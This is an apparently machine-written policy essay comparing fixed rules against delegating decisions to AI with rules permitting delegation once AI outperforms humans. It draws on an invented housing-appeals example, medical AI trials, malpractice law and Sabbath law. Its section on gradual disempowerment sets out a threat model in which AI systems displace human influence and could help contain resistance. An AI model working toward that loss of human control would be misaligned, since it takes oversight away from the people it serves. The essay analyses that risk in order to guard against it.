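# Fixed Lines Against Delegating Decisions to AI, Compared With Rules That Delegate Once AI Performs Better

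## The two kinds of rule and the problem they are meant to solve

People now delegate to artificial intelligence (AI) systems some decisions that officials, doctors and soldiers used to make. Rules about this delegation come in two kinds. A fixed line, or bright-line rule, forbids delegating a kind of decision however well the machine performs. A performance-contingent rule allows delegation once an AI system meets or beats a stated standard, usually the performance of the people who now do the job. Delegation includes both letting a machine issue the decision and following its advice so regularly that it makes the decision in effect. Sabbath observance, medicine, data protection law and the law of weapons all supply examples of one kind of rule or the other. The choice between them is hardest under competitive pressure, when an actor that holds back loses out to rivals that delegate.

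Suppose a town council must decide whether an AI system may rule on housing appeals. The town and its figures are invented. About 600 people a year appeal after the council refuses them social housing or ranks them low on the waiting list. A panel of three officers hears each appeal and takes about ten weeks to decide it. A software company offers a system that reads the file, questions the applicant and issues a ruling with reasons the same afternoon.

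If the council adopts a fixed line, it resolves that no AI system may decide a housing appeal and that no panel may routinely adopt an AI system's recommendations. The resolution has to cover recommendations because a panel that signs 598 of 600 machine drafts has delegated the work. The company's trial results do not affect the resolution. Even if the system made half as many mistakes as the panel, the line would stand, and anyone defending it would have to acknowledge that the council was knowingly accepting the extra mistakes.

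If the council adopts a performance-contingent rule, it allows an AI system to decide appeals once the system does so at least as well as the panel. The council then has to define "as well". It might have housing lawyers review rulings on 300 past appeals without knowing which came from the system, and require that they find no more errors in the system's rulings than in the panel's. It must also decide who runs the test, how often, and whether the panel gets the work back if the system's performance later declines. Under this rule, the only reason to keep a human panel is that people currently do the job better. If AI systems keep improving, the rule will eventually permit the council to delegate appeals to one, but it doesn't specify when.

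If we consider only housing appeals, the performance-contingent rule seems plainly better, because applicants get quicker and more accurate rulings. The case for a fixed line has to rest on other grounds, and its most developed version concerns what happens when thousands of councils, firms and ministries all make the same sensible choice.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without any AI system plotting against anyone.

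Kulveit and colleagues start from the observation that large institutions serve people tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. Institutions do so partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and so have had reasons to educate people and give them a say. Firms have needed workers, who then had wages to spend. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Their closest example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue instead of its citizens' taxes and so has less need to listen to them. This is suggestive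 evidence, though oil states differ from an AI-run economy in many ways.

The housing panel is a small example of this dependence. If the council adopts a cruel allocation policy, it needs the panel's officers, who live in the town, to apply it, and they can interpret it generously, complain to a newspaper or resign. If an AI system does their work, the council no longer needs them, and this removes a check on the council that nobody designed and no statute mentions. Deliberate steering weakens too, because councillors still hold the votes but come to rely on AI systems to determine what the law permits and which policies would work.

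The next step in the argument is that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. A council that saves money on every lawful refusal could acquire a system that is exceptionally good at finding lawful grounds to refuse. Losses in one sphere then spread to others, as when firms that profit from automation spend the profits on lobbying for more of it. At the end of this process, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any way that matters.

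Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can do harm as readily as good. The state can check the market through regulation, and voters and the press can check the state, but they point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing both governments and public attitudes. They add that fixing a problem in one place can shift it to another. If the state supports citizens who lose their jobs to AI, those citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on their taxes.

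Everyone in this story can act reasonably. The council is right that the system rules better than the panel, and the tax office and the employer may be right about their own systems. Each compares a machine with a person on a specific task. These comparisons leave out what the person also contributed by being someone the institution could not do without. A performance-contingent rule leaves this out too, since its test counts only errors in rulings. Competition adds pressure to delegate. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose ground to firms that give it up, and states face a similar choice. Kulveit and colleagues do not treat prohibition as a cure, because they expect limits on AI to encourage circumvention and serve mostly as stopgaps.

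The paper distinguishes two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their comforts and may grow richer, but their share of influence shrinks. In the town, for example, housing appeals are fast and fair and elections take place on schedule, but the decisions that shape the town come from systems that neither residents nor councillors can follow. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some respects produce and circulate more art than ever but remain marginal within the states around them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy on paper, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. An applicant might then win a fair housing appeal but still go without a home because the town has none to offer.

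Relative disempowerment is the harder of the two to guard against because it may produce no warning signs. Every figure the council publishes about its appeals could improve while it happens.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that delegation alone does not disempower people while they keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. On their account, the loss is permanent only if the transfer of authority erodes human agency and realistic ways of restoring it disappear, and each of those steps needs its own argument. If the council can cancel the contract next month and still employs officers who know how to hear an appeal, it has given up little beyond the 600 decisions a year. The cancellation clause is much less useful if those officers have left and nobody at the council can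 tell a good ruling from a bad one.

### Would people simply let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, published in August 2026, Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that the public would passively accept this. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse and omit feedback that would slow the change. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters struck in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. The European Union, China and the United States also regulate AI so differently that a uniform, worldwide slide looks unlikely. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could itself provoke an upheaval that redirects or stops its development, a possibility he calls a "social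 singularity".

The objection applies to the weakest part of the argument, the claim that many local handovers add up to something nobody can reverse. But it overstates how much the argument leaves out. Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, redistribution and stronger democratic procedures at some length, and give reasons why each could fail. They say little about organised conflict beyond suggesting that AI-equipped security forces could contain it.

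In their defence, the precedents that Jedlička cites come from a world in which employers still needed people. The screenwriters' strike had force because studios could not yet make their programmes without writers, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs would lack that force. The machine-breakers mostly lost, and Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. People also need a grievance to revolt, and they would have few in a town where appeals are decided faster and more fairly. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a failed revolt might entrench the existing order.

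The remaining criticism still gives substantial reason to think that a smooth slide and a single worldwide outcome are less likely. It also makes rules against delegation relevant, since a law that keeps a decision in human hands is exactly the kind of restraining feedback that Jedlička finds missing. Whether such laws hold depends a good deal on their form.

### Rules and standards

In law, a rule settles what is required before anyone acts ("drive no faster than 30 miles an hour"), while a standard leaves a judge to decide afterwards ("drive at a reasonable speed"). *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out the right content in advance. Standards cost more to use, both for people who want to know what they may do and for the adjudicator who judges what they did. People also conform more closely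 to a rule when they can cheaply find out what it requires.

Frequent use therefore favours rules over standards. If a rule costs *D* more to draft than a standard and saves *d* each time somebody applies it, it recovers the extra cost after *D/d* applications. Suppose a precise rule would cost the council £30,000 more to draft, but save £5,000 each time the council had to decide whether a system was fit to hear appeals. The rule would break even at the sixth decision. That would take one year if the company updated its system every two months and each update needed a fresh decision.

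The sum leaves out the cases a rule fits badly, both those it catches that its drafters would have let through and those it misses that they would have wanted to catch. A woman fleeing a violent partner may need a ruling tonight, but under the fixed line she has to wait for the panel, even if every officer on it would trust the machine with her case. A line drawn around appeals also does not restrict the software that scores the original applications, where most of the harm may occur. A standard would fit both situations better, but people have to apply it afresh in each case, and they can be wrong, tired or under pressure from the finance department.

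*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when its content is set. A fixed line on appeals has its content from the start and is very simple, so it is easier to draft than most rules because nobody needs to investigate how good the machines are. A performance-contingent rule can also have its content from the start, if the council writes down the 300 files, the measure of error and the pass mark. It is a standard only if the council permits delegation "when the system is good enough". In practice the numerical version tends to become more like the vague one, because housing law changes, new kinds of appeal arrive that the 300 files do not cover, and someone has to judge whether the old pass mark is still meaningful.

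### Why a line can be easier to hold than a point on a slope

Comparing rules by the work of drafting them and judging cases leaves out how a first exception affects the next request. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this effect with a story in which someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. Gandhi accepts because he will still be strongly pacifist and can give the money to charity. The offer is then repeated. The original Gandhi might be content to stop after five pills, at 95% of his pacifism. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth, and he minds violence a little less and sees no disaster in going down to 90%. If each version of Gandhi accepts a further drop of five points, he eventually becomes a killer without any version having chosen that outcome.

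Alexander's remedy is to commit in advance to a limit, which he calls a fence. Before taking the first pill, Gandhi gives his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he takes more than five. The limit must be at a Schelling point. In game theory, this is an option that people converge on without conferring because it stands out from the alternatives, and it is named after the economist Thomas Schelling.

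Schelling's main example was nuclear weapons. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that by the end of the 1950s the United States could build nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs. Judged by performance, a small nuclear depth charge used far out at sea was hard to distinguish from an ordinary munition, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wanted to break down a distinction he considered false. His opponents argued that once armies used any nuclear weapon, there was no natural place to stop. They wanted a "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional arms, and they defended it even where crossing it looked harmless. When somebody proposed in the 1970s to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns, Schelling saw arms controllers and energy analysts reject the idea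 unanimously and without argument. They thought that even good nuclear explosions were bad and should stay that way.

The council's choice has the same structure. "No machine decides an appeal" stands out, while "Machines decide appeals about parking spaces and storage units" is one of many similar rules, and next year's council will ask why it excludes appeals about garages. Alexander's account of coalitions also applies. He imagines a country where many small religions, each with 1% of the population, let the government ban one another in turn until the survivors are too few to resist. In the town, a tenants' group, a disability charity and the officers' union would probably never agree on which appeals are too delicate for a machine, but they could all defend a rule that machines decide none. If the council goes through the appeals category by category, each group has a reason to give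 up the categories that the others care about.

Schelling warned that someone who dislikes a fixed line may try to break it when little is at stake, so that it no longer holds when the stakes are high. He cites the suggestion that Dulles valued the idea of using atomic bombs to relieve the besieged French at Dien Bien Phu partly because it would make such bombs acceptable later. A company that offers to handle only the uncontested appeals, at no charge, may have a similar plan.

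None of this proves that a line should be set at zero. Gandhi's best policy in the story was to take five pills. Alexander also notes that several European countries ban Holocaust denial and have not gone on to ban unpopular opinions in general, so an exception can hold when tradition marks its limit or the limit is obvious. Schelling did not claim to know whether the nuclear taboo would have recovered from a breach, and he allowed that luck may have helped it survive. Governments have only occasionally been tempted to use nuclear weapons, whereas a backlog would tempt the council to delegate every week.

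Alexander's test for a real slippery slope is whether a policy changes people's willingness or ability to oppose the next one. Delegated appeals could change both. Residents get used to same-day rulings. Officers who expect a machine to take over the work have less reason to become good at it, a process that Kulveit and colleagues describe for whole economies. The next comparison is then between the machine and a weaker panel. Unlike a fixed line, a performance-contingent rule is vulnerable to this because it judges the machine against human performance, which can decline.

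### What a rule might preserve

If the council adopts the fixed line, whether the line has worked ten years later will depend on which of three things it was meant to protect.

The first is the rule itself, which may still stand in the council's constitution with no recorded breach. The second is the human role that the rule names, in which three officers read the file, hear the applicant and make up their own minds. The third is human influence over outcomes, meaning that what residents want still affects who gets a home.

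The rule can stay in force after the officers have stopped making the decisions, if they sign whatever draft the system gives them. They would then keep formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but lose real authority, the actual control over what is decided. Officers can also decide cases themselves and still have little influence over the scheme. Three conscientious officers might hear every appeal in full while an AI system writes the allocation policy, sets the points and forecasts the budget. The panel would then have real control over only a few dozen marginal cases in a scheme that no person designed.

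People might even keep their influence without either of the others. A council could let the system decide every appeal, and residents could still change the criteria at an election, remove the system if they disliked its rulings, and call on trained people to take over. Those residents might well have more say over housing than people in a neighbouring town where a human panel still decides appeals.

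## How permission to delegate becomes a duty to delegate

Suppose the council's panel rules correctly on 90% of housing appeals and the AI system on 92%. Out of 600 appeals a year, the panel gets 60 wrong and the system 48. If the council keeps the panel, it accepts twelve extra wrong rulings a year, and some of them will leave a family in a hostel when the law entitles it to a home. These applicants never agreed to bear these errors to protect human influence, and most will not find out that they have, so anyone who prefers a fixed line owes them a justification.

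### The case for judging by results

*Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) applies this reasoning to courts, where many people find it hardest to accept. Volokh, an American law professor, imagines software that competes against human judges at writing judicial opinions. Volokh argues that if the software regularly wins and engineers can protect it against hacking, society should in principle accept it as a judge, even though its rulings involve no human judgment. According to Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018), Volokh would have a panel of people assess the opinions, and finds it hard to say why anyone should prefer judges "proven to produce a worse work product".

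The test is appealing partly because it applies equally to people and machines. Nobody can directly inspect a human judge's thinking either, so appeal courts and litigants work from what the judge wrote. The test also gives institutions that rarely count their own mistakes a good reason to start. The council would have to measure the panel's error rate, which may be uncomfortably high, before it could compare anything.

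Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that results are not enough. On this view, a valid judicial decision has to rest on the right kind of reasons. An AI system's prediction of how a good judge would decide, even if accurate, would rest on correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. The objection has some force for housing appeals, because an applicant who loses needs reasons that she can contest. It has much less for a breast scan, where the patient mainly wants to know whether she has cancer. It also assumes that AI works by matching word patterns, which is harder to maintain when a system can set out an argument that a lawyer can check step by step. That argument might not be what produced the ruling, but the same is true of the arguments human judges write.

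For a decision like a diagnosis, then, the case for judging by results is strong. It leaves open who does the judging.

### Who sets the test

A rule that delegates decisions once AI performs better must specify, among other details, how to measure performance. That choice alone can determine whether a decision is delegated, as Microsoft's tests of its diagnostic system illustrate.

The system, MAI-DxO, works through a case in stages, asking for information, ordering tests and revising its diagnosis as results arrive. In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* that tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the system found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and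 in 22% without. On a set of more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

Microsoft had published a similar comparison the year before. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that the system solved up to 85% of the journal's cases, more than four times the rate of experienced physicians. The 21 physicians, all American or British generalists, scored 19.9%. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* noted that they had to work without search engines, textbooks or colleagues. The machine's score barely changed between the two studies, but its advantage fell to a little over twofold when the doctors could look things up. A hospital whose rule required the machine to be three times as accurate as its doctors would have had to delegate under the 2025 results but refuse under the 2026 results.

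On either set of figures, the system is clearly better at this task than a generalist working alone, but a hospital needs broader evidence than that. EconoTimes points out that Microsoft did not compare the system with teams of specialists, and that simulated cases cannot show whether patients would do better. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians reach independently.

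Microsoft also built the system, and its researchers set the conditions for the doctors. This isn't evidence of bad faith, but a small buyer, such as a council with 600 appeals a year, is unlikely to pay for its own trial. It will probably rely on Microsoft's, so it needs to know exactly what the company tested. Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, a physician's commentary on the *Science* study, observes that the underlying AI models still account for most of the system's performance and that Microsoft's method of coordinating them adds to it. If that is right, a trial passed with one model is weak evidence of how the product will perform after the supplier switches to another.

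A Swedish trial of breast screening, which used a measure closer to what patients care about, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. In the AI group, software scored each scan for risk, marked suspicious areas, and sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers that came to light between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

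This trial is much better evidence for delegation than a simulation, but it tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't support removing them. It did let the software decide how much human attention each scan received, and for most women that meant one reader instead of two.

The test result that triggers a handover needs to be defined more carefully than "at least as well". On the council's test of 300 past appeals, a panel that is right 90% of the time should make about 30 mistakes, and a system that is right 92% of the time about 24. Two equally good decision-makers could easily differ by six mistakes through luck. If the company may resubmit its product every two months, it gets six chances a year to pass by luck. The council could demand a larger margin or a larger test, but either would delay the use of a system that really is better, and each year of delay would mean twelve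 more wrong rulings.

Utah and Illinois have set very different rules for using AI in health care. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the system could issue renewals in that class by itself. That threshold is weak unless officials also decide how many errors among the 250 would stop the handover. Illinois chose a fixed line for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which became law in August 2025, bars AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions. On paper, only the legislature can lift the ban, whatever the results of any trial. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work, and may adopt a treatment plan that AI has drafted if they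 review and approve it.

### How "may" becomes "must"

These trials don't oblige doctors to use AI, but *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019) explains why American malpractice law eventually would. A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the doctor fell below the standard of care, meaning the ordinary skill of a reasonably competent doctor in the same situation. Courts once judged this by local custom, so a doctor who did what nearby colleagues did was usually safe from liability. A growing number of states now judge it by what would have been reasonable, so a whole profession can be negligent.

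The standard of care can change quickly once a technology is shown to work. In 1910 a court in Washington State refused to treat failure to take an X-ray as clear negligence, after hearing that doctors used X-rays only out of extreme care. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could support a malpractice claim, and by 1961 the duty to X-ray injuries was firmly established. Automated defibrillators became standard equipment for first responders about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. In 1974 Washington's Supreme Court went further and held an eye specialist liable for not giving a cheap glaucoma test that the profession did not routinely give to patients under 40. Other courts did not follow that ruling directly, but Froomkin and colleagues see it as a sign of where the law was going.

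They expect AI diagnosis to spread more easily than most inventions. A new surgical technique brings its own risks and requires training, and a scanner costs millions of dollars. A diagnostic program can run anywhere, and a clinic only has to send it the data. Misdiagnosis is also a major source of malpractice claims and, by the estimates they cite, affects 5% to 20% of consultations. Once the evidence shows that the program makes fewer mistakes, a hospital that relies on human diagnosticians is taking a legal risk. Courts can hold it liable without new legislation, by asking what a reasonable hospital would have done.

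The pressure to defer is strongest on a doctor who disagrees with the machine. If she follows its diagnosis and it is wrong, she has still met the standard of care unless any competent doctor would have noticed the mistake. But if she wrongly overrules it, the patient's lawyer will ask why she rejected the more accurate source. Deferring would be safer for her even if she were right in most of these disagreements. Froomkin and colleagues find a telling precedent in aviation law, where a court may infer negligence if a pilot switched off the autopilot in a crisis.

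Professional ethics can also support a duty to delegate. In a 2016 book chapter on "expert robots", Ian Kerr and the philosopher Jason Millar argued that if people trust human experts because of their record, they have the same reason to prefer a robot with a better one, even when a human expert disagrees with it. Froomkin and colleagues draw on that chapter to suggest that a doctor might have an ethical duty to defer to the machine even when she believes her own diagnosis is better.

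Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, extends the argument to ordinary life. Krook argues that once AI reliably makes better decisions, people who decide for themselves seem to be choosing worse outcomes for no reason, and institutions start to resist human decisions. Krook compares this to conservatorship, in which a guardian takes over the affairs of someone who cannot manage them, and assumes that the AI acts in people's best interests. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a court appoints a guardian for a named person and can end the arrangement, while no court would oversee a general habit of deferring to AI. Krook also treats lost autonomy as a harm that no benefit can make up for, and many patients would disagree. The claim about institutions does not depend on that premise, though, and the malpractice argument shows one way it could come true.

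Cost adds to the pressure to delegate. At first hospitals keep all their doctors to check the machine, so they pay for both. To save money, they then give each remaining doctor more diagnoses to review, and the doctors stop checking carefully and only look quickly for absurd results. Froomkin and colleagues expect that eventually the doctors will rebel, their insurance will use up much of the savings, or the machines will become so reliable that insurers and hospitals push the doctors out altogether.

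The council is not subject to malpractice law, but an applicant whom the panel wrongly turned down could make much the same complaint, that the council used the less accurate method when its own rule allowed the better one.

This is a prediction about American courts, and Froomkin and colleagues accept that a country with a centrally run health service might make the change by administrative order. The prediction also depends on evidence that a machine is superior in real care, which simulated cases do not supply. Its weakest step may be the assumption that courts would recognise superiority promptly and correctly, since history suggests that they can be too quick to do so.

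### Why the duty is hard to undo

Early studies of electronic fetal monitoring, which tracks a baby's heartbeat during labour, suggested that it would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but by then monitoring was the standard of care, and juries continued to find against doctors who had departed from it. Froomkin and colleagues cite an estimate that American hospitals use it in about 85% of births. Once a practice is the legal standard, a doctor who departs from it because of newer evidence risks liability, so few do, and the practice remains customary.

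AI diagnosis could become even harder to reverse because it would reduce the supply of radiologists. If hospitals need fewer radiologists, students choose other specialties and training posts disappear. The evidence was mixed in 2019. Many students at 17 Canadian medical schools said fear of displacement by AI put them off radiology, but the share of applicants choosing diagnostic radiology in the United States had just reached its highest level since 2010. If the shortage does come, hospitals will have fewer people who could take the work back or recognize that they should.

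Diagnostic systems of the kind Froomkin and colleagues describe also depend on doctors for their data, because they learn from scans that panels of doctors have labelled. When a manufacturer brings out a sharper scanner, doctors can usually read the new images straight away, but the system needs newly labelled images, and by then there may be few doctors left who can label them. Sometimes an old system can supply the labels instead. For example, a clinic could photograph the same mole with an old camera and a new one, and use the old system's diagnosis to label the new picture. Doing this with CT scans would expose many patients to extra radiation.

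If AI also chooses treatments, hospitals stop gathering the evidence that could prove it wrong. A system that always recommends drugs for a certain cancer produces no new data on how radiation would have worked. Mistakes also surface slowly, since a tumour the system misses may go unnoticed for years. Froomkin and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident the system was still as good as when the courts first required it, though they do not claim that it must get worse. They consider missed improvements the larger risk.

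This analysis is partly out of date because it assumes that developers need a large labelled dataset for each task, whereas products like MAI-DxO rely heavily on general-purpose models. Checking a system's answers is still difficult, whatever its design, because someone has to establish the right answer independently before anyone can know whether the system found it.

Froomkin and colleagues consider about ten remedies and have reservations about all of them. They reject a general rule that doctors need not use AI, because it would deprive patients of better diagnoses and do nothing about the financial pressure. They think it would be better to protect doctors who overrule the machine, except in cases of gross negligence, but that this would probably encourage too many overrides. They settle on a standard of care that requires both the machine and meaningful review by a doctor, so a hospital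 that used the machine alone would not meet it. A doctor who overruled the machine would have to defend her reasons, but the disagreement would not in itself count as negligence.

This remedy is effectively a fixed line, because it would apply even after the doctor's involvement had started to make the average diagnosis worse. Froomkin and colleagues acknowledge that it would be expensive, that some patients might be unable to afford the combined service, and that the proposal has "a whiff of the Luddite". They also leave the courts to decide what counts as a meaningful review. A doctor with too many scans to review properly can satisfy the rule by signing each one.

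### One-way drift

The housing appeals example shows the same problem with invented numbers. The council's rule gives appeals to the system once it is more accurate than the panel, and returns them if the panel becomes more accurate again. The system starts at 88% accuracy and gains two points a year, so it matches the panel's 90% in year 1 and passes it in year 2. The officers then stop hearing appeals, and their accuracy falls by two points a year because they are out of practice. In year 5 the supplier replaces the underlying model and withdraws the old one, and the system's accuracy falls to 86%.

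| Year | AI system | Panel | Who decides | Wrong rulings out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 90% | Panel | 60 |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | Panel | 60 |
| 2 | 92% | 90% | AI system | 48 |
| 3 | 94% | 88% | AI system | 36 |
| 4 | 96% | 86% | AI system | 24 |
| 5 | 86% | 84% | AI system | 84 |

In year 5 the council compares the system's 86% accuracy with the panel's 84% and keeps the system. This is the right choice given the current panel, since the officers would get 96 appeals wrong. But the town is worse off than in year 0, when the panel got 60 wrong, and the rule does not detect the decline.

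Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *h* the panel's current accuracy and *h*₀ the panel's accuracy before the handover. Under the rule, the council delegates whenever *a* is greater than *h*. Because delegation lowers *h*, a system with accuracy between *h* and *h*₀ qualifies even though it is less accurate than the original panel was. The gap between *h* and *h*₀ is six points in year 5. If the officers kept losing skill at the same rate, it would be 16 points by year 10, and the council would still delegate to a system that was right only 75% of the time.

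The example does not show that delegation was a mistake. From year 2 to year 4 the system prevented 72 wrong rulings, and 24 extra errors a year would take three years to cancel that gain. If the supplier fixed the fault within months, delegation would still have prevented far more errors than it caused. If the system never got worse, the officers' decline would not make rulings less accurate, and the case against delegation would depend on lost influence alone. The drift matters most when a fall in the system's accuracy lasts and nobody can take over from it.

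### Can the rule be repaired?

The simplest repair is an expiry date. The council might let the permission lapse after three years unless councillors renew it, so that somebody has to look at the figures and defend them in public. But if the renewal test is the same as the original one, the result is the same. A permission that began in year 2 comes up for renewal in year 5, when the system beats the panel by two points and passes. An expiry date also gives the council little leverage over a supplier who knows that the panel could not cope if the permission lapsed.

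The council could instead fix the human baseline at 90%, the panel's score before the handover. The system would then fail the test in year 5. That is an improvement, because the council would learn that the service had deteriorated. It would still have no good replacement, since giving the appeals back to officers, who score 84%, would add twelve more wrong rulings. It could demand the old model back, look for another supplier or retrain the panel, but each takes time. The baseline also goes out of date. A score on appeals under an old housing law may be a poor guide to performance under a new one, and the council would need capable humans to set a new baseline.

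So the fixed baseline only works if the council also keeps people who can do the job. Suppose the panel keeps hearing a random tenth of the appeals, 60 a year, and that this is enough to keep its rulings 90% accurate. In year 4, when the system is right 96% of the time, this causes three or four extra wrong rulings. In year 5 the council still has a panel that is more accurate than the system, although it would have to train more officers before the panel could hear all 600 appeals again. The council would also still need a separate test, because 60 appeals are too few to detect a four-point difference reliably.

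The three or four people who get a wrong ruling as a result have a fair complaint. Froomkin and colleagues raise this problem about a control group of patients who would receive no AI diagnosis. They think this is probably a non-starter if doctors believe that AI is better, because the control group would knowingly be given worse care. The council could avoid the problem by having officers decide cases in parallel, without seeing the machine's ruling or affecting the applicant. Froomkin and colleagues consider a medical version of this, in which AI companies employ doctors to shadow their machines, but doubt that it would attract people as able as those who now treat patients. They see more promise in a tax on medical AI to fund a small corps of expert radiologists who would check the machines, produce new training data and respond to emergencies. They warn that it would be hard to decide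 how large the corps should be, because there would be few market signals of how many experts are enough. A council could also cut such a corps in a difficult year without anyone noticing for some time.

None of these repairs addresses the combined effect of many handovers, which concerns Kulveit and colleagues. A council could keep skilled staff in reserve for housing appeals, school places and parking fines and still find that AI systems make nearly all its decisions. A cap on total delegation would address this. The council might let AI systems make no more than half of its decisions about individual residents. Once it reached that limit, a department that wanted to hand over appeals would have to wait until another department took some decisions back. Councillors would then have to decide where human judgment matters most, which they don't have to do when each system is tested separately.

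It is hard to decide what a cap on delegation should count. Parking fines far outnumber housing appeals but matter much less to the people concerned, and a single decision about allocation policy can matter more than either. If every decision counted equally, the council would have an incentive to keep people on trivial work and delegate the most influential decisions. Weighting decisions by importance would be fairer, but officials would argue over the weights, and a department short of money would have good reason to call its decisions minor. A cap is also a fixed line, although it limits the total instead of a particular kind of decision, and once the quota is full it leads to the same avoidable mistakes.

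## How the Sabbath works as a fixed line

The Jewish Sabbath (Shabbat in Hebrew) leaves much less to argue about than a cap on delegation, where officials would have to argue every year about what counts towards the cap. Jews have kept the Sabbath for well over two thousand years. For about 25 hours, from before sunset on Friday until nightfall on Saturday, observant Jews do no work of certain defined kinds, no matter how much it would earn or how well they would do it. The rule restricts people's work and does not directly concern machines, which limits what we can learn from it about delegation. But few fixed lines have come under so much pressure for so long, and rabbis have recorded in detail how they developed this one and where they allowed exceptions.

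### The parts of the rule

The Ten Commandments forbid work on the seventh day but do not define work. The Mishnah, a code of rabbinic law from around 200 CE, lists 39 categories of forbidden work. The list, as translated in COJS's *Mishnah Shabbat 7:1-2*, begins with sowing, ploughing and reaping, and goes on to include grinding, baking, shearing, spinning and weaving. Jewish Theological Seminary's *Mishnah Shabbat 7:2* sorts the categories into four groups, covering the work needed to produce bread, clothing, scrolls and shelter.

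The list prohibits acts by kind, regardless of effort. Someone may carry chairs from room to room all afternoon but may not write a short note. This makes the rule easy to check, because nobody has to judge how tiring or profitable an activity was. Rabbis can also apply the list to inventions without amending it. They treat typing as a form of writing, for example, and running a petrol engine as a form of kindling fire.

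Rabbis never settled why there are 39 categories of labour (*melachot*). *Introduction to the Mitzvot of Shabbat* gives two explanations from the Talmud, the commentary on the Mishnah. One matches the categories to the labours involved in the Tabernacle, the Israelites' portable sanctuary, and the other matches their number to how many times words for "labour" appear in the Torah. *39 Melachot of Shabbat* (2020) argues that the list was first added to clarify a detail in the preceding passage, about how many sin-offerings a forgetful person owes. People have kept the rule for centuries without agreeing on the reason for its contents. A rule that delegates decisions once AI performs better cannot last in this way, because it depends on one particular reason.

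The rabbis added further prohibitions around the 39 categories, following a maxim in the Mishnah to "make a fence around the Torah". A rabbinic fence stands some way in front of the limit, so that a careless person crosses the fence first, whereas in Scott Alexander's story about Gandhi the fence was the limit itself. The Talmud forbids reading alone by an oil lamp on Friday night because a reader might absent-mindedly tilt the lamp to feed the flame, which counts as kindling. In the Talmud's account, Rabbi Ishmael ben Elisha knew the reason for this rule and declared that he would read and not tilt the lamp. In one version he stopped himself just in time, and in another he tilted it and wrote in his notebook that he would bring a fat sin-offering once the Temple was rebuilt.

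A related principle, *lo plug* ("they did not distinguish"), keeps a protective rule in force even where the reason for it doesn't apply. The ban on reading by lamplight holds even if the lamp hangs too high for anyone to reach. Similarly, the rabbis restricted medicine for minor ailments because people might grind the ingredients, and many Orthodox authorities still apply the restriction to factory-made pills. Someone with a mild ailment puts up with it for no direct benefit. But nobody has to decide on a Friday night whether their own lamp or self-control is good enough to justify an exception, a judgment that Rabbi Ishmael got wrong even though he was as well qualified as anyone to make it.

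The rule gives way completely when a life is at risk. The Talmud derives this partly from a verse in Leviticus about living by the commandments, and partly from the argument that breaking one Sabbath for a sick person lets that person keep many more. Possible danger to life is enough to override the rule, and rescuers should not wait for a court's permission.

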